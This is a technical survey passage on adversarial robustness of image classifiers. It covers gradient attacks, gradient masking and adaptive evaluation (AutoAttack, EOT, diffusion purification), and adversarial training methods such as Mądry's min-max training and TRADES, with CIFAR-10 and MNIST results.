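Noise drawn uniformly from the box is also shorter than a typical attack. At 8/255, its ℓ2 length is about 1.0, while the maximum is 1.74. But making the noise longer does not make it as effective as the attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. In the median case, the networks classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and a gradient attack succeeded on 90.0%. For each image on which the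 attack succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations up to a chosen multiple of the attack's ℓ2 length, and counted the noise as successful if any one of them caused a misclassification.

Random noise twice as long as the attack's perturbation caused the classifier to mislabel 0.17% of these images. The share rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. On ImageNet's larger photographs, noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation caused a ResNet-50 to mislabel 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

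Adding random noise to the training images does not remove the weakness either. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, networks trained this way were 1.08% accurate under PGD on CIFAR-10 and 5.23% accurate on MNIST. Sutton and colleagues found that even large training noise did not make their CIFAR-10 networks much less vulnerable, and it lowered their accuracy considerably.

### Many small changes in the same direction

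Brau and colleagues measured how quickly an undefended ResNet-56's margin (the gap between its top two scores) shrinks as one CIFAR-10 image is perturbed. On the original image the margin was 10.2, so the network gave its answer about 27,000 times the probability of the runner-up. Along the gradient direction, the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, a seventh of the usual ℓ2 budget. A confident prediction can therefore still be easy to attack. For the same image, a network designed to limit how fast its scores can change had a guaranteed safe distance of 0.24.

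These figures illustrate the linear argument of Goodfellow and his co-authors. Suppose, for simplicity, that the margin falls at a constant rate and that all 3,072 values matter equally. A change of length 0.07 then moves each value by 0.07/√3,072, or about 0.0013, which is a third of a grey level. Each of these moves lowers the margin by 10.2/3,072, or about 0.003, and together they reduce it from 10.2 to zero.

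With random signs, the changes typically add up to 0.003 × √3,072, or about 0.18, which is less than a fiftieth of the margin. Even noise drawn uniformly from the full 8/255 box would typically shift the margin by about 2.6, while an attacker with the same budget could in principle lower it by 250. One image is weak evidence, but the distance agrees well with the table above, where ResNet-50 misclassifies most images at a budget of 0.001.

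Close to an image, the boundary between two classes may be nearly flat, and the shortest way across it is in a single direction. Random noise is spread over thousands of directions, so very little of it falls along that one. Sutton and his co-authors prove that the chance of random noise crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, provided the image stays some distance from the boundary. In a model where typical images lie closer to the boundary as the dimension rises, random noise does cause errors. Because this distance makes a network stable under noise, testing the network with noise does not reveal its weakness to attack.

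A theorem in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* covers a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian clouds of points, with perturbations limited in ℓ2 length. If the classifier may fail on a fixed share of the perturbations around each point, however small, its extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the dimension. The extra error does not shrink with d if the classifier must withstand every perturbation.

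Real networks depart from this linear picture in two ways. If the loss were linear all the way out to 8/255, FGSM would break almost every CIFAR-10 image, but the wide ResNet kept 32.7% accuracy. The linear approximation holds over the shorter distances at which most images already fail, but not out to 8/255. Noise also does more harm than a flat boundary would allow. In 3,072 dimensions, random noise ten times as long as the attack should cross a flat boundary about once in 65 million draws. Sutton and his co-authors broke two images in five with 2,000 draws each, so either the boundary must curve at that distance or the noise must disturb the scores more systematically.

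### Predictive but fragile features

The linear argument does not explain why training gives a network's scores such steep slopes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the slopes follow real patterns in the data. In their account, these patterns predict the label on new images as well as on training images, but a very small change to an image can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy relies on them because they help it classify correctly, although people do not.

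"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a test of whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from PGD perturbations. Each CIFAR-10 training image was altered slightly, using PGD on an undefended network, towards a class picked at random, and was then labelled as that class. To a person, most of the new set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked "ship", for example. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The visible content of the training pictures had no connection with their labels, so the network must have learned from the perturbations.

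This version may be flawed because the perturbations might add faint traces of more robust features, such as a hint of a ship's outline, that agree with the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they gave every class the label of the next class in a fixed order. The visible content was now consistently misleading, so a network that relied on it would get the ordinary test images wrong. Accuracy fell to 43.7%, still far above chance. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh (2019) found that such traces could account for some of the accuracy in the random version, but not in the second.

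The account would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data should pick up the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern for one network would also reverse it for another.

Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) showed that the explanation does not cover every case. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images. Some perturbations therefore contain patterns useful for classification, while others exploit quirks of a single network. The relabelling experiment shows that the first kind exists, but not how much of the collapse in accuracy under PGD it causes.

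Several rival accounts attribute the vulnerability to the shape of the class boundary rather than to the data's features. Sutton and his co-authors mention two. Under "boundary tilting", natural images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible images, and the boundary runs at a shallow angle to it, so a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. Under the "dimpled manifold" hypothesis, training leaves the boundary lying almost along the sheet, with shallow dents that put each image on the correct side. Both would produce the short distances that Brau and his co-authors measured, so we cannot choose between the accounts from those distances alone.

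## When a PGD test overstates robustness

Accuracy near zero under PGD shows that a network is vulnerable, but high accuracy may mean only that the search missed the adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

Gradient masking is a common reason that PGD tests miss adversarial examples. The defence's gradients become useless to the attacker, but adversarial examples still exist. The flat scores in Biggio and colleagues' PDF test were an early case. To find out whether a defence masks its gradients, a tester needs an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence.

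### Why the search fails

The simplest cause is a search that stops too early or takes steps of the wrong size. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr and three co-authors, describes a CIFAR-10 ensemble whose accuracy fell from 48.4% to 7% under better settings. The team then tried the Brendel–Bethge attack, which, unlike PGD, starts from a heavily altered image that the network already gets wrong and follows the class boundary back towards the original. With a few repeats, this attack lowered accuracy to 0%. The ensemble's designers had tried many attacks, but three of them were closely related and took only ten steps each, so their agreement was weak evidence of robustness.

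PGD can also fail, less obviously, when a network is very confident. Taking the gradient's sign makes up for the tiny cross-entropy gradients of such a network, but once the probability of the correct class is close enough to 1, a computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing the network's predictions. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein demonstrate the problem on a defended CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. PGD achieved little until they divided the scores by a constant.

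Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner noticed these vanishing gradients in 2017, according to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), and replaced the cross-entropy with losses that use the scores directly. The best-known Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss is

CW = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y,

the highest wrong score minus the correct one. For a correctly classified image this is the margin with its sign reversed. It turns positive when the answer becomes wrong, and its slope does not fade as the network grows more confident. Carlini and Wagner used it to look for the smallest change that works. Their targeted version has an extra setting, κ, for how far the chosen wrong class must lead. With κ = 0, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, a slight further disturbance may undo the attack. PGD can simply maximise the CW loss in place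 of the cross-entropy.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports the reverse substitution, in which the Carlini–Wagner attack used probabilities instead of raw scores. Its success rate dropped to 88.62% on a network trained without regularisation, and the cross-entropy loss was zero on the images where the attack failed.

Some defences contain an operation with no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked such defences with a differentiable stand-in. The attacker passes the image forward through the real operation but computes the gradient through a smooth function that approximates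 it. For JPEG compression, which returns nearly the same image, the stand-in can be the identity function, which passes the gradient back unchanged. These gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. The designers of thermometer encoding had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, and the stand-in attack lowered this to 0%.

Random layers weaken PGD because each gradient reflects a single random draw, and the next draw may require a different change to the image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step to reduce the accuracy of a network that dropped neurons at random to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally impossible,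 but EOT lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network erred ten times out of ten.

Averaging gradients also helps against a deterministic network with a jagged loss. A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make its scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. The robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this type fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

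### Three large re-evaluations

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their reported accuracies held up.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences and circumvented every one, using only well-known techniques. They chose the defences before attacking them and report all thirteen, so they did not select their successes. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

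Croce and Hein ran one fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, on 49 deterministic networks with published defences. For 48 of them, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps. In nine tests of randomised defences, AutoAttack with EOT always gave a lower accuracy than reported, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

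The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 results, all for ℓ∞ budgets of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported accuracy | After re-evaluation | Re-evaluated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
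| Mixup inference (averages over blends with other images) | 57% | 43.9% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| ME-Net (drops and reconstructs pixels) with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Network of Wang and Zhang (2019) | 66.9% | 26.9% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

Several of these additions made adversarial training less effective. It kept nearly 50% accuracy without thermometer encoding, but only 30% with it. The same network kept more than 40% without the ME-Net step and 32% with it. This is probably because the designers trained against an attack that their own defence had weakened, so training never included the worst images. Mixup inference raised accuracy only slightly, from 42.5% to 43.9% on the same network.

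### How AutoAttack works

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches another class, again for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
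- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's scores and uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

A CIFAR-10 image that survives all the attacks has withstood 1,900 gradient-based steps as well as the 5,000 queries. Using several attacks matters because any one of them can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left 89.48% of the images correctly classified when it used the cross-entropy loss and none when it used the DLR loss. On all nine MNIST networks, none of the other attacks did better than Square Attack.

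Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, so the user chooses only the total number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ box, and Auto-PGD checks at fixed points whether to halve it. In a 100-step run, these checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it goes back to the best image found so far. At a budget of 8/255, the step size therefore starts at 16/255 and may shrink to 8/255, 4/255 and so on, so the search first explores the box and then refines its best result.

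The DLR loss divides the CW loss by another difference between scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose that the top three scores are 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class in front and the others far behind. The DLR loss is then −2/5, or −0.4. If the network's designer multiplies every score by 100, it is −200/500, which is still −0.4. The CW loss changes from −2 to −200. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct score shrinks from about 0.12 to about e⁻²⁰⁰, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Adding a constant to every score changes none of the three losses.

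Changing the loss matters more than changing the step rule. Across the 43 networks defended against ℓ∞ attacks, Croce and Hein measured an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the best fixed-step version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD gave 54.00% on the same loss and 48.53% on the DLR loss.

### What RobustBench admits, and where AutoAttack fails

Bunzel still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Croce and colleagues admit to it only classifiers that a standard test such as AutoAttack can measure reliably. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many defences that only make the attacker's search harder. They also exclude randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof of robustness, so an excluded defence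 isn't necessarily weak.

Entrants must have a public paper and normally share the network's weights. The maintainers then repeat the AutoAttack test, and if an outside attack reduces accuracy further, they list the lower figure in a separate column.

A k-winners-take-all network met all three rules, but AutoAttack still overstated its robustness. The network's reported accuracy under attack was 52.4%, and AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop, and running it 30 times instead of once lowered accuracy to 7.40%. An attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as a random search like Square Attack, so a large further drop from Square Attack suggests gradient masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

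Other attacks may find weaknesses even when that warning does not appear. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. It also cites evidence that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. The number of networks affected does not measure the size of the errors, which can be tiny. For the three leading CIFAR-10 entries of 2021, an additional targeted attack lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.06 points.

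### Diffusion purification

Purification tries to remove an attacker's perturbation by passing the image through a generative model, which has learned what realistic pictures look like, before an ordinary classifier labels it. PixelDefend (2018) claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. It dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for that computation when calculating the gradient, and measured 9% accuracy.

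Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time, revived the idea. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds noise to the incoming image to swamp the perturbation, then uses the model to remove both. This defence is hard to test because the noise is random and because the cleaning takes dozens of passes through a large network, whose intermediate results need more memory than most machines have. Lee and Kim (2023) report in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that Nie and colleagues computed the gradient with the adjoint method, which avoids storing all those results, and then ran AutoAttack. Lee and Kim asked whether this method gives the most effective gradients.

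DiffPure's original test apparently overstated its robustness. The reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29%, but the procedure that Lee and Kim recommended lowered it to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) describes a still stronger test, which computes the full gradient by storing some intermediate results and recalculating the rest. With many PGD steps and many random draws per step, this test lowered accuracy to 45.83%. It used 512 images, so chance could shift that figure by about four points either way, which is too little to explain the drop of about 25 points from the reported accuracy.

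More recent work suggests even this figure may be too high. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues (2025) found faulty gradients and too few random draws in earlier tests of diffusion purification. When they corrected both problems, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

*NADD* (2026) reports an accuracy 3.16 points above the previous best purification method on a wide ResNet. Its method also beats adversarial training under AutoAttack but falls behind under PGD with EOT, so the AutoAttack result is weak evidence that it is more robust than adversarial training.

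*AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with EOT tests them better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that it can compare these defences with adversarial training. The comparison is unfair even though both defences face the same attack, because that attack may be close to the strongest possible against one and much weaker than the strongest possible against the other.

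Classifiers built on a diffusion model's internal features have a similar weakness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that their accuracy drops substantially under EOT, and instead uses diffusion models to improve adversarial training.

### A checklist for reported robust accuracy

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a longer checklist for testers, with the warning that a useless defence can satisfy every item while a strong one fails some. The same caution applies to these questions for a reader:

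- Does the paper state the dataset, the norm, the budget and the number of test images?
- Did the attack target the whole defence, with a stand-in for any layer without useful gradients and an average over any randomness?
- Did the testers add steps and restarts until accuracy stopped falling, and did they try a margin-based loss as well as the cross-entropy?
- Does PGD break more images than FGSM, random sampling and attacks that use no gradients? Adversarial examples from another network lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, when its designers' own white-box attack had left 80%.
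- Does accuracy fall to the level of guessing at a very large budget? The designers of the error-correcting ensemble reported nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, enough to turn any picture plain grey.
- How accurate is the same network under the same attack without the new component, or with adversarial training alone?
- Has anyone other than the designers attacked it, and did they adapt the attack to the defence?

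## Adversarial training and its cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training attacks a network as it learns and trains it on the resulting perturbed images. It was the only approach to survive the re-evaluation by Athalye and his co-authors. On CIFAR-10, the early versions raised accuracy under PGD at the usual ℓ∞ budget from almost zero to between 40% and 60%, but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images.

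### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss on each image with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. Such formulations in robust optimisation go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939.

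A network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, and so has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the inner maximum, the highest loss within the budget, is below log 2, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image. But adversarial training measures only the loss that PGD reaches, which may be lower than the true maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness.

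The training loop repeats four operations:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random start.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the average loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

With k attack steps, each update takes k + 1 forward and backward passes through the network instead of one, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual slowdown as more than tenfold. Mądry and his co-authors saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

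### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The third operation treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and may change as soon as they do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this does not matter. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss within the budget on one image. Suppose that the loss has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ, and that exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

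∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the loss at the worst perturbed image is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small enough step against it reduces that loss. Roughly speaking, this is because a tiny change in the weights moves the worst perturbation only slightly, and a slight move near a maximum hardly changes the loss.

Deep networks do not meet these conditions. Many of their units output zero for negative inputs and rise linearly for positive ones, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. Mądry and his co-authors consider this harmless because the kinks take up no volume, so training should almost never land on one.

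PGD also finds only a local maximum of the loss. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region where that local maximum is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example that PGD found, but may not lower it at a worse example elsewhere in the perturbation budget.

A further difficulty is that several perturbations may tie for the highest loss, and reducing the loss at one of them may increase it at another. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and two perturbations cause losses of 1 + w and 1 − w. At w = 0 both losses are 1. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the update lowers w, say to −0.1. The losses become 0.9 and 1.1, so the highest loss has risen.

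Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that moving the weights against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises this loss, which does not imply that moving the opposite way lowers it. In the example, the worst-case loss rises in both directions. Near-ties between maxima may be common in practice, because their experiments found many separate maxima with almost equal loss.

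The case for the training loop is therefore mainly empirical. In their runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on PGD images fell steadily during training. The random starts probably help, because successive passes attack the same image from different points and so may reach different maxima.

### The networks of Mądry and colleagues

Mądry and his co-authors trained an MNIST network with two convolutional layers against 40-step PGD at a budget of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unperturbed digits correctly, only 0.4 percentage points fewer than after ordinary training, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts.

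For CIFAR-10, they trained against a PGD attack that took seven steps of size 2/255 within a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table also includes networks they trained on FGSM images.

| Network | Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |
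| Ordinary ResNet | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Compared with ordinary training, PGD training cost the smaller network 13.3 points of clean accuracy and the wide one 7.9.

The CIFAR-10 result has held up well. Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than 2 points below the wide network's 45.8% in the table.

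Other tests suggest that PGD training doesn't just hide the gradients. When Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD images on an independently trained copy of the wide network, the original classified 64.2% of them correctly, against 50.0% when the attack used the original's gradients. If a network masks its gradients, images made on a copy often fool it more than images made with its own gradients. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace edges and other visible parts of the picture, whereas those of undefended networks look like noise. In the same paper, PGD attacks on the robust networks with a very large budget often produced images that looked to people like another class.

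The MNIST figure is less reliable. Mądry and his co-authors found that the trained network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter outputs zero until a pixel value passes a threshold, so an attacker can't affect it by changing a pixel that lies more than ε below the threshold. PGD also has no gradient to follow through the filter at pixels slightly below the threshold, even if a larger change would cross it. This may be why Square Attack, which needs no gradients, did so well on the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. Thresholds are not a defence on their own, however. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the networks on every test image.

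### Why training on one-step attacks can fail

FGSM needs only one gradient, so training on FGSM images takes two passes per update instead of eight. However, it can leave a network vulnerable to PGD. The networks in the last two rows of the table above classified FGSM images more accurately than unperturbed ones but misclassified every PGD image.

FGSM tests only one point in the budget, the corner at ε · sign(g). Training on FGSM images lowers the loss at that corner, but it can do so without making the network robust. For example, the loss on an image might start at 0.5, rise to 3 halfway to the corner and fall to 0.2 at the corner. FGSM training uses only the loss of 0.2, so it does not correct the peak. PGD takes small steps and finds it.

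Accuracy under FGSM can even exceed clean accuracy, because the attack computes its perturbation from the correct label in a very regular way and the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. Mądry and his co-authors call this label leaking. The problem is milder with a small budget, because the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD reach nearly the same point.

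The failure can also be sudden. A network may gain robustness for several epochs (passes through the training data) and then lose nearly all of its accuracy under PGD within one epoch, while its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. Starting FGSM from a random point does not reliably prevent it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) describes one run in which a network trained this way at a budget of 16/255 collapsed in the ninth epoch.

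Lin traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which are perturbed training images that fail to mislead the network even though the attack was meant to raise their loss. Training on them bends the class boundary further, which produces more of them, and their number grows quickly when the collapse occurs. Penalising these examples prevented the collapse in Lin's experiments.

The thesis's second explanation concerns the network's layers. During the collapse, the network comes to depend on shortcuts that defeat the one-step attack without providing real robustness. Lin's remedy disturbs the weights during training, by an amount adapted to each layer, to prevent the network from relying on such shortcuts. Both remedies keep the fast one-step attack and change what the network learns from it. With either one, an occasional PGD test on a few hundred images during training would reveal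 a collapse with little extra computation.

### TRADES

Standard adversarial training uses a single loss on the perturbed image, so it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang and colleagues introduced a method with such a setting, called TRADES. They begin by splitting the errors in two. A network fails on an image under attack either because it already misclassifies the image, or because it classifies the image correctly but the class boundary lies within ε of it. Therefore

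robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Without a defence, the wide ResNet of Mądry and his co-authors has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of at least 91.7%. After PGD training, its natural error rises to 12.7%, while its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

An error count has no useful gradient, so training needs a smooth upper bound on it. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the network outputs a single score f(x) whose sign gives the predicted label. Let φ be a nonnegative, decreasing function with φ(0) = 1, such as φ(a) = log₂(1 + e^−a).

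If the network misclassifies x, then f(x)y is zero or negative, and φ(f(x)y) is at least 1. If the boundary lies within the budget, some allowed image x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign to f(x). The product f(x)f(x′) is then zero or negative, and φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) is at least 1 for any positive λ. Adding the two and averaging over the images gives

robust error ≤ average of [ φ(f(x)y) + max_{x′} φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ].

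Zhang and his co-authors prove a sharper version, which bounds how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also show that no bound of this kind can be tighter for every data distribution.

With ten classes, the first term becomes the cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. The second compares the network's class probabilities p(x) and p(x′) before and after the attack:

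TRADES loss = L(x, y) + β · max_{x′} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over classes of p_c log(p_c/q_c), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The weight β is 1/λ. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) reverses the order in the divergence, putting the probabilities for the perturbed image first, which Zhang and colleagues also allow.

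PGD finds x′ here too, but by increasing the divergence rather than the cross-entropy. The divergence has its minimum of zero at the original image, so its gradient there is zero and PGD could not move from that point. TRADES therefore starts from the image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. The second term does not contain the label, so TRADES can also apply it to unlabelled images.

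A hypothetical example with two classes shows the effect of β. Suppose one network is confident on a clean image but its output changes a lot under attack, while another is less confident and its output changes less.

| Network | Probability of the correct class, clean | Under attack | Loss at β = 1 | Loss at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| Steady | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

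The confident network has the lower loss at β = 1, but the steady network has the lower loss at β = 6. A higher β makes training favour networks whose predictions change little, even if they fit the labels less closely.

Zhang and colleagues measured this trade on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
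| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first gains in robustness take away little clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 points of robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by more than 5, and beyond 3 the network loses more clean accuracy than it gains in robustness. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

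On a wide ResNet, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under 20-step PGD. Mądry et al.'s network reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack. With β = 1, TRADES was slightly ahead of that network on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%, so its advantage did not come only from trading clean accuracy for robustness.

Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered these TRADES results by less than a quarter of a point. The results could still overestimate robustness, a problem that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines, so a team that trains with TRADES should also test its network with AutoAttack.

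### How clean accuracy falls with the budget

Tsipras and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each perturbation budget and tested each one at the budget it was trained for. They also tried training on batches in which half the images were unperturbed. The same architecture reached 92.20% accuracy on unperturbed images after ordinary training.

| Budget | Clean accuracy, all images perturbed | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, half perturbed | Robust accuracy |
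|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 90.13% | 69.10% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 88.27% | 55.60% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 84.72% | 37.56% |
| ℓ2 0.08 | 91.77% | 84.70% | 92.04% | 83.94% |
| ℓ2 0.31 | 88.38% | 68.69% | 88.95% | 67.29% |
| ℓ2 1.25 | 75.75% | 39.76% | 81.74% | 34.45% |

The loss in clean accuracy grows from 2.6 points at a perturbation budget of 2/255 to 12.6 points at 8/255. Mixing unperturbed images into training at 8/255 recovers about 5 points of clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by about 4, the same trade-off that β controls. The loss is again smaller on MNIST, where clean accuracy falls from 99.31% to 97.37% at a budget of 0.3 and does not fall at 0.1.

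Whether adversarial training raises or lowers clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With very few training images, it raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because the perturbed images acted as extra data. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This is evidence against the idea that the loss is due only to scarce data, at least for networks of this kind.

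### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and his co-authors constructed a simple distribution to show that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

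Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average predicts the label well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that much towards the wrong class. The average then has mean −0.03y, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

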